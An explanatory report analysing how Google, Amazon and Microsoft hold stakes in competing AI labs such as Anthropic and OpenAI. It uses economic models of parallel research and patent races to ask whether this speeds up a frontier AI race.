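# Cloud companies that fund rival AI labs, and whether this speeds up the race

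## The question and the terms it needs

Google builds the Gemini family of AI models through its wholly owned research lab, Google DeepMind. It also owns part of Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini for many of the same business customers. Google held 13.4 percent of Anthropic when the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, resells Claude to its own cloud customers and keeps a fee on those sales. Around the time of the listing, it released Gemini 4 Neon, an AI agent for writing software, which NDTV Profit, in *Alphabet Shares Spike Nearly 5% After Opening Bell*, counted among Google's efforts to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

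Amazon owns slightly more of Anthropic than Google does and sells its own Nova models. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a much smaller part of Anthropic. It also develops models. Anthropic told investors that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

Does an investor that funds several rival labs make the most advanced AI arrive sooner than if it backed only one? Such an investor may also be responsible for the competition between the labs, in addition to each lab's own conduct.

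A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centres at the largest scale and rents computing power to other firms. In this report, the term covers Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It excludes Nvidia, which also holds shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic but mainly sells chips. A frontier lab is a developer of the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. DeepMind is also an in-house lab, meaning that a hyperscaler owns and runs it.

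Hedging means holding interests in several competitors to gain whichever one wins. Siegler, in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, called the hyperscalers' stakes "clear hedges on their own internal AI work". Google owns one lab and part of its rival, while Amazon and Microsoft have bought into both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary shareholders can hedge in a similar way, and Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), expected most institutional investors to end up holding the whole field. But unlike a pension fund with shares in every AI company, a hyperscaler also trains models and decides who gets chips.

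### Why labs need outside money and computing power

A lab makes a new model in a training run, during which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers to fit huge amounts of data. Anthropic warned investors that a run may last weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail, as Financial Express reported in *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Even a successful model does not earn money for long. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (2026), so a lab that missed a generation or two would soon have little to sell.

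For years these costs were much higher than sales. Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the first half of 2026, its operating loss narrowed to $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion.

By then cash was no longer the tightest limit. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its share sale, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Yet by 30 September 2026 it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Compute, short for computing power, means the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab needs to train its models and run them for customers. Anthropic said it competes for compute with some of the world's richest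 technology companies, many of which build rival models and own their data centres.

A hyperscaler can therefore help a lab with money, compute, or both in one deal. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $20 billion more in Anthropic, on top of at least $13 billion already paid, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. That would be about three times Amazon's total investment, so the headline investment figure gives only a rough idea of how much support the lab received.

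### What counts as a race

In this report, a "race" is a contest in which each lab develops AI faster, or spends less on safety, than it would if its rivals were not trying to be first. People often use the word more loosely, for any fast-moving industry.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this idea. A lab divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research that makes models less likely to cause harm. A chip put to one use is unavailable for the others. Labs race when each picks the research share that is best for itself, taking its rivals' choices as given. Gan compares that outcome with a common rule, a single research share that binds every lab and gives the labs the best result as a group. The model is an illustration built on assumed numbers, not an estimate of any real lab's speed. Even labs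 under a common rule would have some reason to hurry, because profit today is worth more than profit later, so speed alone does not prove a race.

A race can speed up capability work or reduce the effort spent on safety, and either can happen without the other. Gan holds the safety share fixed and lets the speed of research vary. An older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, does roughly the reverse. Each firm has a given level of ability and decides how much safety to give up to win, and every cut gives its competitors a reason to cut too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) combines the two effects in an argument mainly about the United States and China. It argues that a race leaves less time for work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and draws resources away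 from it.

Some evidence suggests that labs see the trade-off in these terms. Anthropic told investors in a filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that do without them. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. The warning is weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves, because a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of. The conditional position on slowing down is stronger evidence, because it makes one lab's pace depend on what its rivals do.

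### Compared with what

Whether funding a portfolio of labs speeds up AI depends on what the investor would otherwise have done with the money. One alternative is the single bet, in which the investor puts all the money into one lab. Another is to spend nothing on AI and instead build warehouses or pay the money out to shareholders.

Suppose a large cloud company has $20 billion and there are two equally good AI labs, A and B, which for simplicity have no other funds. If the company gives each lab $10 billion, the field has $20 billion more than if the company had spent the money on warehouses. AI would very likely advance faster as a result.

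Compared with a single bet on A, the same portfolio adds no money. It splits the money between A and B, which can slow A down. Gan assumes that a lab's pace rises with the square root of the compute it puts into research, so four times the compute doubles the pace. On that assumption, A with half the money advances at about 71 percent of the speed it would reach with all of it. Competition from B might push A to make up the difference, but A would have to double the share of its compute that goes to research, which is impossible if that share is already above half. Real labs have other backers and other rivals, which would make both effects smaller than in the example.

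The same portfolio could speed up AI development compared with no investment but slow it down compared with investing in a single lab. People who disagree about whether Google's stake in Anthropic accelerated the field may be comparing it with different alternatives.

It also matters which lab would have received the single bet. Google would most obviously have chosen DeepMind, leaving Anthropic to find other backers. Whether that would have calmed the contest depends partly on how labs behave when they trail. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe moves. Unsafe moves paid more immediately and advanced a player faster, but raised the chance of a setback if that player went on to win or tie. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe moves. If labs behave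 similarly, a single bet that gives one lab a long lead could reduce the pressure on the leader but still lead the others to cut corners. A two-person game is very different from a contest between companies, so the result is better taken as a warning against assuming that a wide gap is safe.

Portfolio-level acceleration here means the combined effect of all an investor's stakes on the speed of the field, beyond each stake's effect on its own lab. The comparison with a single bet isolates this effect. If Google's money lets Anthropic train a model three months earlier, that is the stake's effect on Anthropic. If DeepMind and OpenAI then speed up their own work because Anthropic has come closer, the whole field moves faster in a way that looking at Anthropic alone would miss. The combined effect can also be negative, if holding several stakes gives the investor a reason to prefer less intense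 competition.

### Added money and moved money

The example with two labs assumed that nobody else would have provided the money. In practice, some of an investor's money is added to the field, meaning it raises total spending on frontier AI. Some is only moved, because it replaces money that another investor would have supplied or comes out of another lab's budget.

Models of racing differ on whether a new lab adds resources to the field. In Gan's model each lab has its own compute, so a third lab brings new resources and the field grows by half. Gan contrasts this with work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which more labs split a fixed pool of resources and the split itself shifts the pool towards speed. A cloud company's stake in a lab could resemble either case, depending on where the money came from.

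The answer has probably changed over time. In May 2023 Anthropic raised $450 million in a round led by the venture firm Spark Capital, when few investors outside the largest technology companies were investing billions. At its listing in November 2026 the company raised about $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. Google bought roughly $10 billion more at the same price in a private sale alongside the listing. With that much demand, other buyers would likely have bought those shares if Google hadn't. The market value of a stake is a poor measure of how much money the investor supplied. By the listing Google had paid in about $33 billion for shares worth about $147 billion, and the difference is a paper gain, money Anthropic never received.

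Compute is harder to replace than cash. Anthropic pointed out that most of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, mainly at one manufacturer, TSMC, and that factories elsewhere may not make up for a disruption in the foreseeable future. While chips are scarce, a new billion dollars may do little more than move them from one lab to another at a higher price. In the long run, the money can still increase the total supply of compute if it pays for data centres and factories that nobody would otherwise have built. A hyperscaler's investment may therefore add money to AI development some years before it adds chips.

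### Four forces, and a separate question of blame

An investor's portfolio can affect the speed of the race in several ways, some of which may slow it. Funding more labs adds competitors, and each may hurry more because it has more rivals. A shareholder in several rivals gains less when one beats another, so a shared interest may soften the rivalry. Contracts can also reward growth. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* describes Amazon's agreement to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in instalments, released as the lab reaches set levels of computing capacity. An investor with models of its own also has a reason to speed up its own lab and perhaps to favour it. Anthropic raised the danger of such favouritism by its cloud suppliers, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

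How strong each force is, and whether they speed up the field overall, are questions of cause and effect, separate from whether the investor has done anything wrong. One person can believe that Google's money sped up AI and welcome it, because they expect the benefits to outweigh the dangers. Another can believe that Google's money changed nothing, since someone else would have paid, and still think Google should not have invested.

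Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so an investor might have meant to strengthen a careful lab and still ended up pressing the others to go faster. A shareholder without votes also can't slow a lab down in the same ways as one who can replace its directors.

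## What Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold in competing AI labs

Google was the first of the three companies to hold interests in competing AI labs. It already owned DeepMind when it bought a stake in Anthropic in 2022. Amazon bought into Anthropic in 2023 and into OpenAI in 2026. Microsoft backed only OpenAI until 2023, when it also invested in Inflection, a start-up that trained its own general language models. It bought a very small stake in the French lab Mistral in 2024 and agreed to invest in Anthropic in late 2025.

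The table lists what each company has paid, what it has promised and how much of each lab it owns. A larger investment does not always bring a larger share. Amazon has promised more money to OpenAI than to Anthropic but would own a much smaller share of OpenAI, because it bought into Anthropic early and cheaply. The amount and timing of the money affect how fast a lab can go, and the size of the share affects how much the investor gains or loses when one lab beats another.

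| Investor | Lab | First investment | Paid | Still promised | Latest known share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind | 2014 | Reported £400 million to buy DeepMind | Funds it as part of the company | 100% |
| Google | Anthropic | Late 2022 | About $33 billion (November 2026) | Up to about $10 billion (November 2026) | 13.4% (November 2026) |
| Google | Safe Superintelligence | By April 2025 | Undisclosed | None known | Undisclosed |
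| Google | xAI, through SpaceX | 2015 | Part of a $1 billion round shared with Fidelity | None known | SpaceX shares worth $94.1 billion (July 2026) |
| Amazon | Anthropic | September 2023 | $18 billion (June 2026) | Up to $15 billion (June 2026) | 14.6% (November 2026), more if its notes convert |
| Amazon | OpenAI | February 2026 | First payment of $15 billion | Up to $35 billion, on conditions (February 2026) | About 6% if it pays everything at the February 2026 price |
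| Amazon | Its own Nova models | December 2024 (first release) | Funds them as part of the company | – | 100% |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 2019 | $11.6 billion (September 2025) | $1.4 billion (September 2025) | About 27% (October 2025), probably lower since |
| Microsoft | Inflection | June 2023 | Part of a $1.3 billion round shared with Nvidia and others | None known | Undisclosed |
| Microsoft | Mistral | February 2024 | €15 million | None known | Well under 1% |
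| Microsoft | Anthropic | November 2025 | Pledge below, plus at most about $6 billion in November 2026 | Up to $5 billion (November 2025) | Under 5% (November 2026) |
| Microsoft | Its own MAI models | August 2025 (first general text model) | Funds them as part of the company | – | 100% |

The figures for Anthropic are firmer than those for OpenAI because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company's finances and owners, before selling shares to the public. OpenAI had not yet listed when Anthropic did. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) described OpenAI as the industry's next major listing. Outsiders therefore learn about OpenAI's owners mostly from announcements by OpenAI and its investors, who choose what to disclose.

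### Why the percentages differ between reports

Google's percentage stake in Anthropic depends on which shares are counted. Anthropic had about 13.22 billion shares outstanding after its listing, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus. The fully diluted count, which also includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those owed to employees, is about 18.14 billion. Google's roughly 1.77 billion shares are 13.4 percent of the outstanding shares but 9.8 percent of the fully diluted count.

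Press figures for Google's stake in Anthropic differ partly because they count it differently. Fortune (2026) put the stake at about 14 percent in June, citing court documents. In October, a Bloomberg report published in Hindustan Times as *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gave a figure of at least 6.6 percent. Bloomberg's figure was lower because it used a fully diluted count and left out Google's earliest purchase, which Anthropic's prospectus did not itemise, not because Google had sold half its shares.

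Leaving out an early purchase can greatly understate a company's stake, because early investments bought far more shares per dollar. Amazon and Google hold convertible notes, loans that can later turn into shares. Some convert at about $2.09 a share and others at about $5.05, depending on the year of the investment, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). The public paid $83 a share. A billion dollars buys about 478 million shares at $2.09, or 3.6 percent of Anthropic's outstanding stock after the listing, compared with about 12 million shares at $83, or less than a tenth of one percent.

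The table uses outstanding shares for Anthropic because the prospectus does. Microsoft's 27 percent of OpenAI is a diluted figure, so it slightly understates Microsoft's position compared with the Anthropic percentages.

### Google: an owned lab, a large stake and two smaller interests

Google bought DeepMind, then a small research company in London, in 2014. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind.

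By the time of that merger, Google already owned part of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Google had invested about $300 million in late 2022 for roughly a tenth of the company. Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in October 2023 and added another $1 billion in early 2025. These investments were significant but small compared with those that followed.

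In April 2026, Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion. It paid $10 billion at once and tied the other $30 billion to milestones, according to Fortune. Infobae dates the $10 billion to 2024, which looks like a mistake, because Fortune was writing within two months of the pledge and Google's reported investments before 2026 came to little more than $3 billion.

Some of the conditional money arrived within weeks. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, including $15 billion that hyperscalers had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to Anthropic's announcement of the round (2026). Google probably supplied the other $10 billion. By October it had invested about $23 billion in total and had $20 billion left to give, according to the Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times, which is consistent with Google having paid the first $10 billion of the conditional $30 billion by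 then.

Google's most recent payment came with the listing. A March 2026 agreement let Google buy up to $10 billion of shares at the public offering price, and every dollar it spent would reduce what it still owed under its larger pledge. Financer reports that Google used the option in full. That brought its total to about $33 billion, with up to about $10 billion still to come.

Google invested roughly $30 billion of that $33 billion within about eight months in 2026, long after Anthropic had become one of the leading labs. The final $10 billion bought only about 120 million shares, less than 1 percent of the company. Google's early investment was about a tenth of the total, but it probably did more than the later money to keep Anthropic competitive, because Anthropic then had few other backers of comparable size.

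Two days before trading began, an amended prospectus projected that Google would own 13.7 percent of Anthropic after the listing, up from about 12.6 percent before it, Asianet Newsable reported. Google ended up with 13.4 percent because Anthropic increased the public offering from 825 million shares to 980 million, which spread ownership more widely, and set a higher price, so Google's $10 billion bought fewer shares than projected. Google's latest financing agreement limits it to 14.99 percent, though Google can waive that limit.

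Google also holds shares in Safe Superintelligence, a lab that OpenAI co-founder and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started in June 2024. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested alongside Nvidia. Neither disclosed an amount. Safe Superintelligence had said it would release no product before it built a safe superintelligence, so it competed with DeepMind for researchers and chips but not yet for customers.

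Google has an interest in xAI, the developer of the Grok models, through its stake in SpaceX. In 2015 Google and the fund manager Fidelity invested $1 billion in SpaceX, then purely a rocket company, for a combined stake of just under 10 percent. xAI was founded in 2023, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026. In July, Google said its SpaceX stock was worth $94.1 billion, according to a news briefing on the same page as The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. By then, SpaceX's shares had fallen below their listing price.

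Much of SpaceX's value comes from rockets and satellites, so the $94.1 billion is a poor measure of Google's financial interest in Grok. Google also didn't buy the shares as a hedge against its own AI work. But it now owns part of a company that competes with DeepMind and Anthropic, and whose AI subsidiary has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity to Anthropic. Why Google bought the shares matters more for judging its responsibility than for estimating its incentives, which depend on what it holds today.

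### Amazon: a large share of Anthropic and a larger promise to OpenAI

Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and promised another $4 billion in November 2024, both through convertible notes. Amazon made the payments from the third quarter of 2023 to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), which compares Anthropic's prospectus with Amazon's quarterly report.

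In April 2026, Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and said it might add a further $20 billion over time. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that the deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money. Other investors had bought in at a valuation of $380 billion in February, and some had since offered to invest at more than $800 billion. Amazon's $5 billion buys about 1.4 percent of the company at $350 billion, compared with about 0.6 percent at $800 billion. Amazon may have got the lower price partly because it was also offering scarce computing capacity, which Anthropic agreed to pay for in the same deal.

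Press reports have since disagreed about how much Amazon has paid in total. NDTV Profit gave $13 billion, with an option to invest another $20 billion. The Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times gave $18 billion, with up to $15 billion to come. Both add up to $33 billion, and Amazon's own accounts show where the gap lies:

- $8 billion in convertible notes, from 2023 to 2025;
- $5 billion in shares without votes, from the April 2026 deal;
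- $5 billion in further shares without votes, as part of Anthropic's May 2026 round.

As of 30 June 2026, $18 billion had been paid and up to $15 billion was still available. The $13 billion figure leaves out the $5 billion paid in May, which was the first instalment of the $20 billion. NDTV Profit lists $15 billion of staged financing next to the $20 billion option, but the $15 billion is the remainder of that option, so adding the two would count the same money twice.

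Amazon's agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12 percent, yet the amended prospectus of 17 November projected 14.7 percent after the listing, and the final prospectus gave 14.6 percent. Amazon can waive the cap, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* quotes the amended prospectus as stating that Amazon "has elected not to waive" it.

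The most likely explanation is that the cap and the published percentage are based on different share counts. Amazon holds about 1.92 billion shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). That is about 14.6 percent of the shares outstanding but only about 10.6 percent of the fully diluted count. It would be 12 percent of 16 billion shares, which is between the two totals. So the contract's total probably includes some, but not all, of the shares that Anthropic has promised to issue. This is an inference from the share counts, and the contract may define the total differently.

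By keeping the cap, Amazon holds a smaller stake in Anthropic than it could. If it converted all its notes, it would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8 percent of the company. At the $83 offering price, those shares would be worth about $289 billion, compared with $159 billion for the shares it actually holds. Amazon still holds the unconverted notes, so its 14.6 percent stake understates how much it would gain from Anthropic's growth, far more than Google's 13.4 percent stake understates Google's potential gain.

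Amazon's stake in Anthropic is also large relative to Amazon's own value. On 16 November 2026, at the price range Anthropic was then proposing, Amazon's Anthropic shares were worth 4.8 to 5.4 percent of Amazon's market value, according to November reporting in Asianet Newsable. If every note were converted, the range would be 8.7 to 9.8 percent. Google's stake was worth 3.6 to 4.0 percent of Alphabet's value. Changes in Anthropic's price already affect Amazon's reported profits. Amazon (2026) told shareholders that its net income fell in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic.

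Amazon then invested in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it was raising $110 billion, including up to $50 billion from Amazon. Amazon's first payment was $15 billion, and the remaining $35 billion depended on conditions. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and $840 billion after it, so $15 billion buys about 1.8 percent of the company and $50 billion about 6 percent. Amazon has promised Anthropic a third less, $33 billion in total, and has received more than twice that share, not counting the notes.

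Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, sells both labs' models through Bedrock, a service that lets companies use models from many developers through one account. Bedrock added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the same quarter of 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that he expected six to eight frontier models of similar quality to exist within two or three years, and that most companies would use several, according to Bao Yilong's Wallstreetcn report on the earnings call (2026). If he is right, Amazon does not need to pick a winner, because it earns money from whichever models customers use through Amazon. Jassy has an interest in that forecast, since one dominant model would make Bedrock less useful, but Amazon has invested in line with it.

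Amazon's own models have played a smaller part in this strategy. It released the first Nova models in December 2024, more than a year after first investing in Anthropic. Around the same time, it set up its AGI Lab to make AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) more useful to businesses. The Information reported that Amazon closed the lab in July 2026 during a round of layoffs. The closure affected one research team and did not end Nova, but it came within months of Amazon promising tens of billions of dollars to outside labs.

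Amazon spends far more on its own infrastructure than on either lab. It expected capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, most of it for the cloud business. The $10 billion it paid Anthropic that spring was less than 5 percent of that sum. Counting only its shareholdings would therefore leave out most of the money through which Amazon influences the speed of AI.

### Microsoft: from one lab to several

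Microsoft concentrated its investment in one lab more than Google or Amazon did. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, added more in 2021, and announced a much larger investment in January 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. It committed $13 billion in total, of which it had paid $11.6 billion by September 2025. In June 2023 it also helped lead Inflection's $1.3 billion funding round, alongside Nvidia, Bill Gates and others.

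Microsoft's next investment in another developer was €15 million in Mistral in February 2024, about one eight-hundredth of what it had promised OpenAI. The investment would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round, which raised about €600 million in June 2024 at a valuation of about €5.8 billion. That implies a stake of roughly a quarter of one percent. The investment was too small to change Mistral's pace much on its own. The accompanying distribution deal, under which Microsoft offered Mistral's models to its cloud customers, probably mattered more to both companies.

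In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft held about 27 percent of the new company, a stake it valued at around $135 billion. The stake would have been 32.5 percent if OpenAI had not recently sold shares to other investors. Microsoft's new agreement with OpenAI allowed it to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work) alone or with other partners.

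Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI has probably shrunk. OpenAI sold new shares in the 2026 round that included Amazon, which reduced the percentage held by any owner who did not buy enough to keep up. If Microsoft had bought nothing, the $110 billion announced in February would have reduced its stake to about 23.5 percent. Its actual stake depends on how much it bought in that round and on any shares OpenAI has issued since.

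Three weeks after the October reorganisation, Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $5 billion, and Nvidia promised it up to $10 billion. Seven companies bought $26 billion of shares in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing in November 2026. Google and Nvidia took about $10 billion each, which left about $6 billion for Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Amazon and Alphabet were the only outside companies that Anthropic named as owning more than 5 percent, according to Asianet Newsable, so Microsoft's stake must be no larger than that.

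Microsoft's own AI work grew over the same period. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to lead a new division, Microsoft AI, along with much of the staff of his start-up Inflection. In August 2025 the division released a preview of MAI-1, its first large text model trained entirely in-house. That November, the month of the Anthropic deal, Suleyman announced a team to work towards what he called humanist superintelligence.

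Microsoft now holds a large part of OpenAI, a small part of Anthropic, almost nothing of Mistral, and all of MAI. These differences matter for the argument about hedging, because a shareholder with equal stakes in two rivals neither gains nor loses when a customer moves from one to the other, assuming both earn the same profit on the sale. Microsoft loses when a customer leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, because it owns far more of OpenAI. Amazon's holdings favor Anthropic. The number of labs an investor has backed is therefore a poor measure of how neutral it is between them.

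### Nvidia and the funds that back both labs

Other investors besides the cloud companies also hold stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia promised Anthropic $10 billion in late 2025 and OpenAI $30 billion in February 2026, then bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at Anthropic's listing. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with hardware, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for chip rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Many large funds also own parts of both labs. Coatue had put about $4.75 billion into Anthropic by November 2026, Sequoia $3 billion, and Altimeter and Dragoneer $2 billion each, according to Asianet Newsable. All four had also invested in OpenAI's 2025 funding round. Blackstone, Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and D1 Capital invested in both that round and Anthropic's May 2026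 round. OpenAI had tried to prevent this overlap. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had asked investors in its latest round not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Coatue and D1 were among the firms that led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026.

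## Why more funded labs can mean an earlier arrival and a harder race

An investor that splits its money between several labs can bring a breakthrough forward even if the labs ignore one another. When nobody knows which method will work, three teams trying different methods are more likely than one team to succeed early. Cooperating labs would gain from this too, so it does not amount to a race. But funding a rival can also make labs race, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two effects apart because both speed up progress.

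### Several attempts at once

Richard Nelson, an economist at the research institute RAND, studied parallel projects for the US Air Force in the 1950s. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) treats them as a series of decisions in which a funder starts several projects while they are still cheap, learns from the early results and then chooses which to continue. Nelson returned to the subject in a 1961 journal article. He thought the approach suited a programme best when the technical advance was large, the best design was very uncertain, and a prototype cost little compared with the finished system.

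Labs want large advances, and researchers disagree about which methods will bring them. Nelson's condition about cost fits AI less well because, although small experiments are cheap, an expensive full-size training run is often the only way to find out whether a method works at full size. Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) examined cases in which a few attempts turn out to be worth far more than the rest. It found that the best number of attempts falls as each one becomes more expensive, and rises when the benefits are larger and each attempt is less likely to work. The enormous profits that investors expect from AI are therefore a reason to back many labs, though the enormous cost of each lab reduces how many are worth backing.

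A simple calculation shows how much a split can help. Suppose a lab with budget b succeeds at a random moment, at a rate of λb^ε per month. The number λ measures how easy the problem is. The number ε measures how strongly money speeds up success: if it is 1, doubling the budget doubles the rate, and if it is 0.5, the budget has to quadruple to do the same. An investor with a fixed budget B gives each of n labs an equal part. Each lab then succeeds at the rate λ(B/n)^ε, and the rate at which any of them succeeds is

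λB^ε × n^(1−ε).

The average wait for the first success is one divided by this rate. With three labs and ε at 0.5, the rate is about 1.73 times that of a single lab with all the money, so the wait is 58 percent as long. If the single lab would take 36 months on average, the three labs would take about 21 months on average to produce the first success. The table gives the average number of months until the first success for the same total budget.

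| Assumption | One lab | Two labs | Three labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random success, ε = 0.5 | 36 | 25 | 21 |
| Random success, ε = 0.8 | 36 | 31 | 29 |
| Random success, ε = 1 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Steady progress, ε = 0.5 | 36 | 51 | 62 |

The gain from dividing money among more labs comes entirely from diminishing returns. If the last dollar is as useful in a large lab as the first dollar in a small one, there is no gain.

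In the bottom row, labs make steady progress towards a fixed goal instead of relying on luck. Each lab's speed depends on its budget, so three labs with a third of the money each all arrive after 62 months. Lab A slowed down for the same reason in the earlier example. Frontier AI seems to mix the two cases, since larger training runs have brought fairly predictable gains while new methods turn up unpredictably. Splitting the money is therefore more likely to help when the field needs a new idea than when it needs more chips.

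Splitting the money also helps less if the labs try the same things. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), Dasgupta and Maskin noted that many of the possible strategies for solving a scientific problem are publicly known, and that this is partly true of commercial research too. AI labs read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their approaches probably overlap a good deal. With ε at 0.5, three labs must amount to about 1.7 independent attempts for the split to break even. If they always succeeded or failed together, they would be as slow as in the bottom row of the table.

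Fixed costs limit the number of labs worth funding. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found that the most capable models cost a lot to train but very little to run, which pushes the market towards one producer or a few. Suppose each lab has to spend a quarter of the investor's total budget on staff, data and basic infrastructure before its research begins. With ε at 0.5, funding two labs is then fastest, and funding three is no faster than funding one.

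The calculation also covers only the first success, whereas AI labs build one generation of models after another. After a breakthrough, the winning lab has only a third of the money to exploit it, unless the other labs copy it quickly or the investor moves its funds. Nelson's Air Force could cancel the weaker projects and put all the money into the best one, but a cloud company can't cancel a lab it partly owns, although it can stop adding money.

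### What Operation Warp Speed can and can't show

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020 to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, is a well-known recent case of parallel funding. It backed six main candidates, two in each of three vaccine technologies. By the end of the year US regulators had authorised two, both based on messenger RNA, which had never before produced an approved vaccine. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine followed in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. The candidates from AstraZeneca and from Sanofi with GSK never received US authorisation. A funder that had backed only the two protein-based candidates, Novavax's and Sanofi's, would have waited about a year and a half longer for its first vaccine.

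This supports Nelson's argument about uncertainty, but it is weak evidence about the effect of splitting a fixed sum. The programme added more than $10 billion and paid for factories before the trials ended, so nobody can say how much of the speed came from the number of candidates. Pfizer and BioNTech, whose vaccine was authorised first, accepted a purchase order from the programme but took no development money from it.

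One regulator also held all the vaccine makers to the same trial standards, so a company that was falling behind could not catch up by testing less. AI developers in the United States face no equivalent check before they release a model.

### What each lab spends when another one joins

Patent-race theory combines random success with competition. Several firms pursue the same invention, each chooses its spending based on what the others spend, and the first to succeed takes the prize. In the early models, adding a firm makes the invention arrive earlier, but economists disagreed about whether it makes each firm try harder.

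In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, a firm pays for all its research at the start. A new rival makes the firm less likely to win and earn that money back, so each firm spends less. In 1980 Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that firms pay as they go and stop as soon as anyone wins. A new rival still reduces a firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens the time over which the firm expects to pay, and each firm spends more per month.

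Suppose a third firm joins two others in both Loury's version and Lee and Wilde's, with the square-root returns used above (ε at 0.5) and no preference for early profit. In Loury's version, each firm spends 11 percent less and the invention arrives 29 percent sooner on average. In Lee and Wilde's version, each firm spends 44 percent more per month and the invention arrives 44 percent sooner on average. The invention arrives sooner in both, but only Lee and Wilde's firms race, in the sense that they work faster because they have a rival.

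AI labs fit both descriptions. Anthropic's purchase commitments resemble Loury's payment at the start, since the lab owes much of the money whether or not it stays ahead. But a lab can revise how it divides its chips between research and customers every month, as in Lee and Wilde's model. A new competitor might therefore make labs more cautious about signing long contracts while leading them to put more of their existing chips into research.

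The extra research that rivalry prompts can also be wasteful. Tandon, in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* (1983), accepted that some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but found that competition can produce too much of it. So many firms can enter a field that it does too much research overall, even when each firm does less than society would want. An investor who funds additional labs is paying for that entry.

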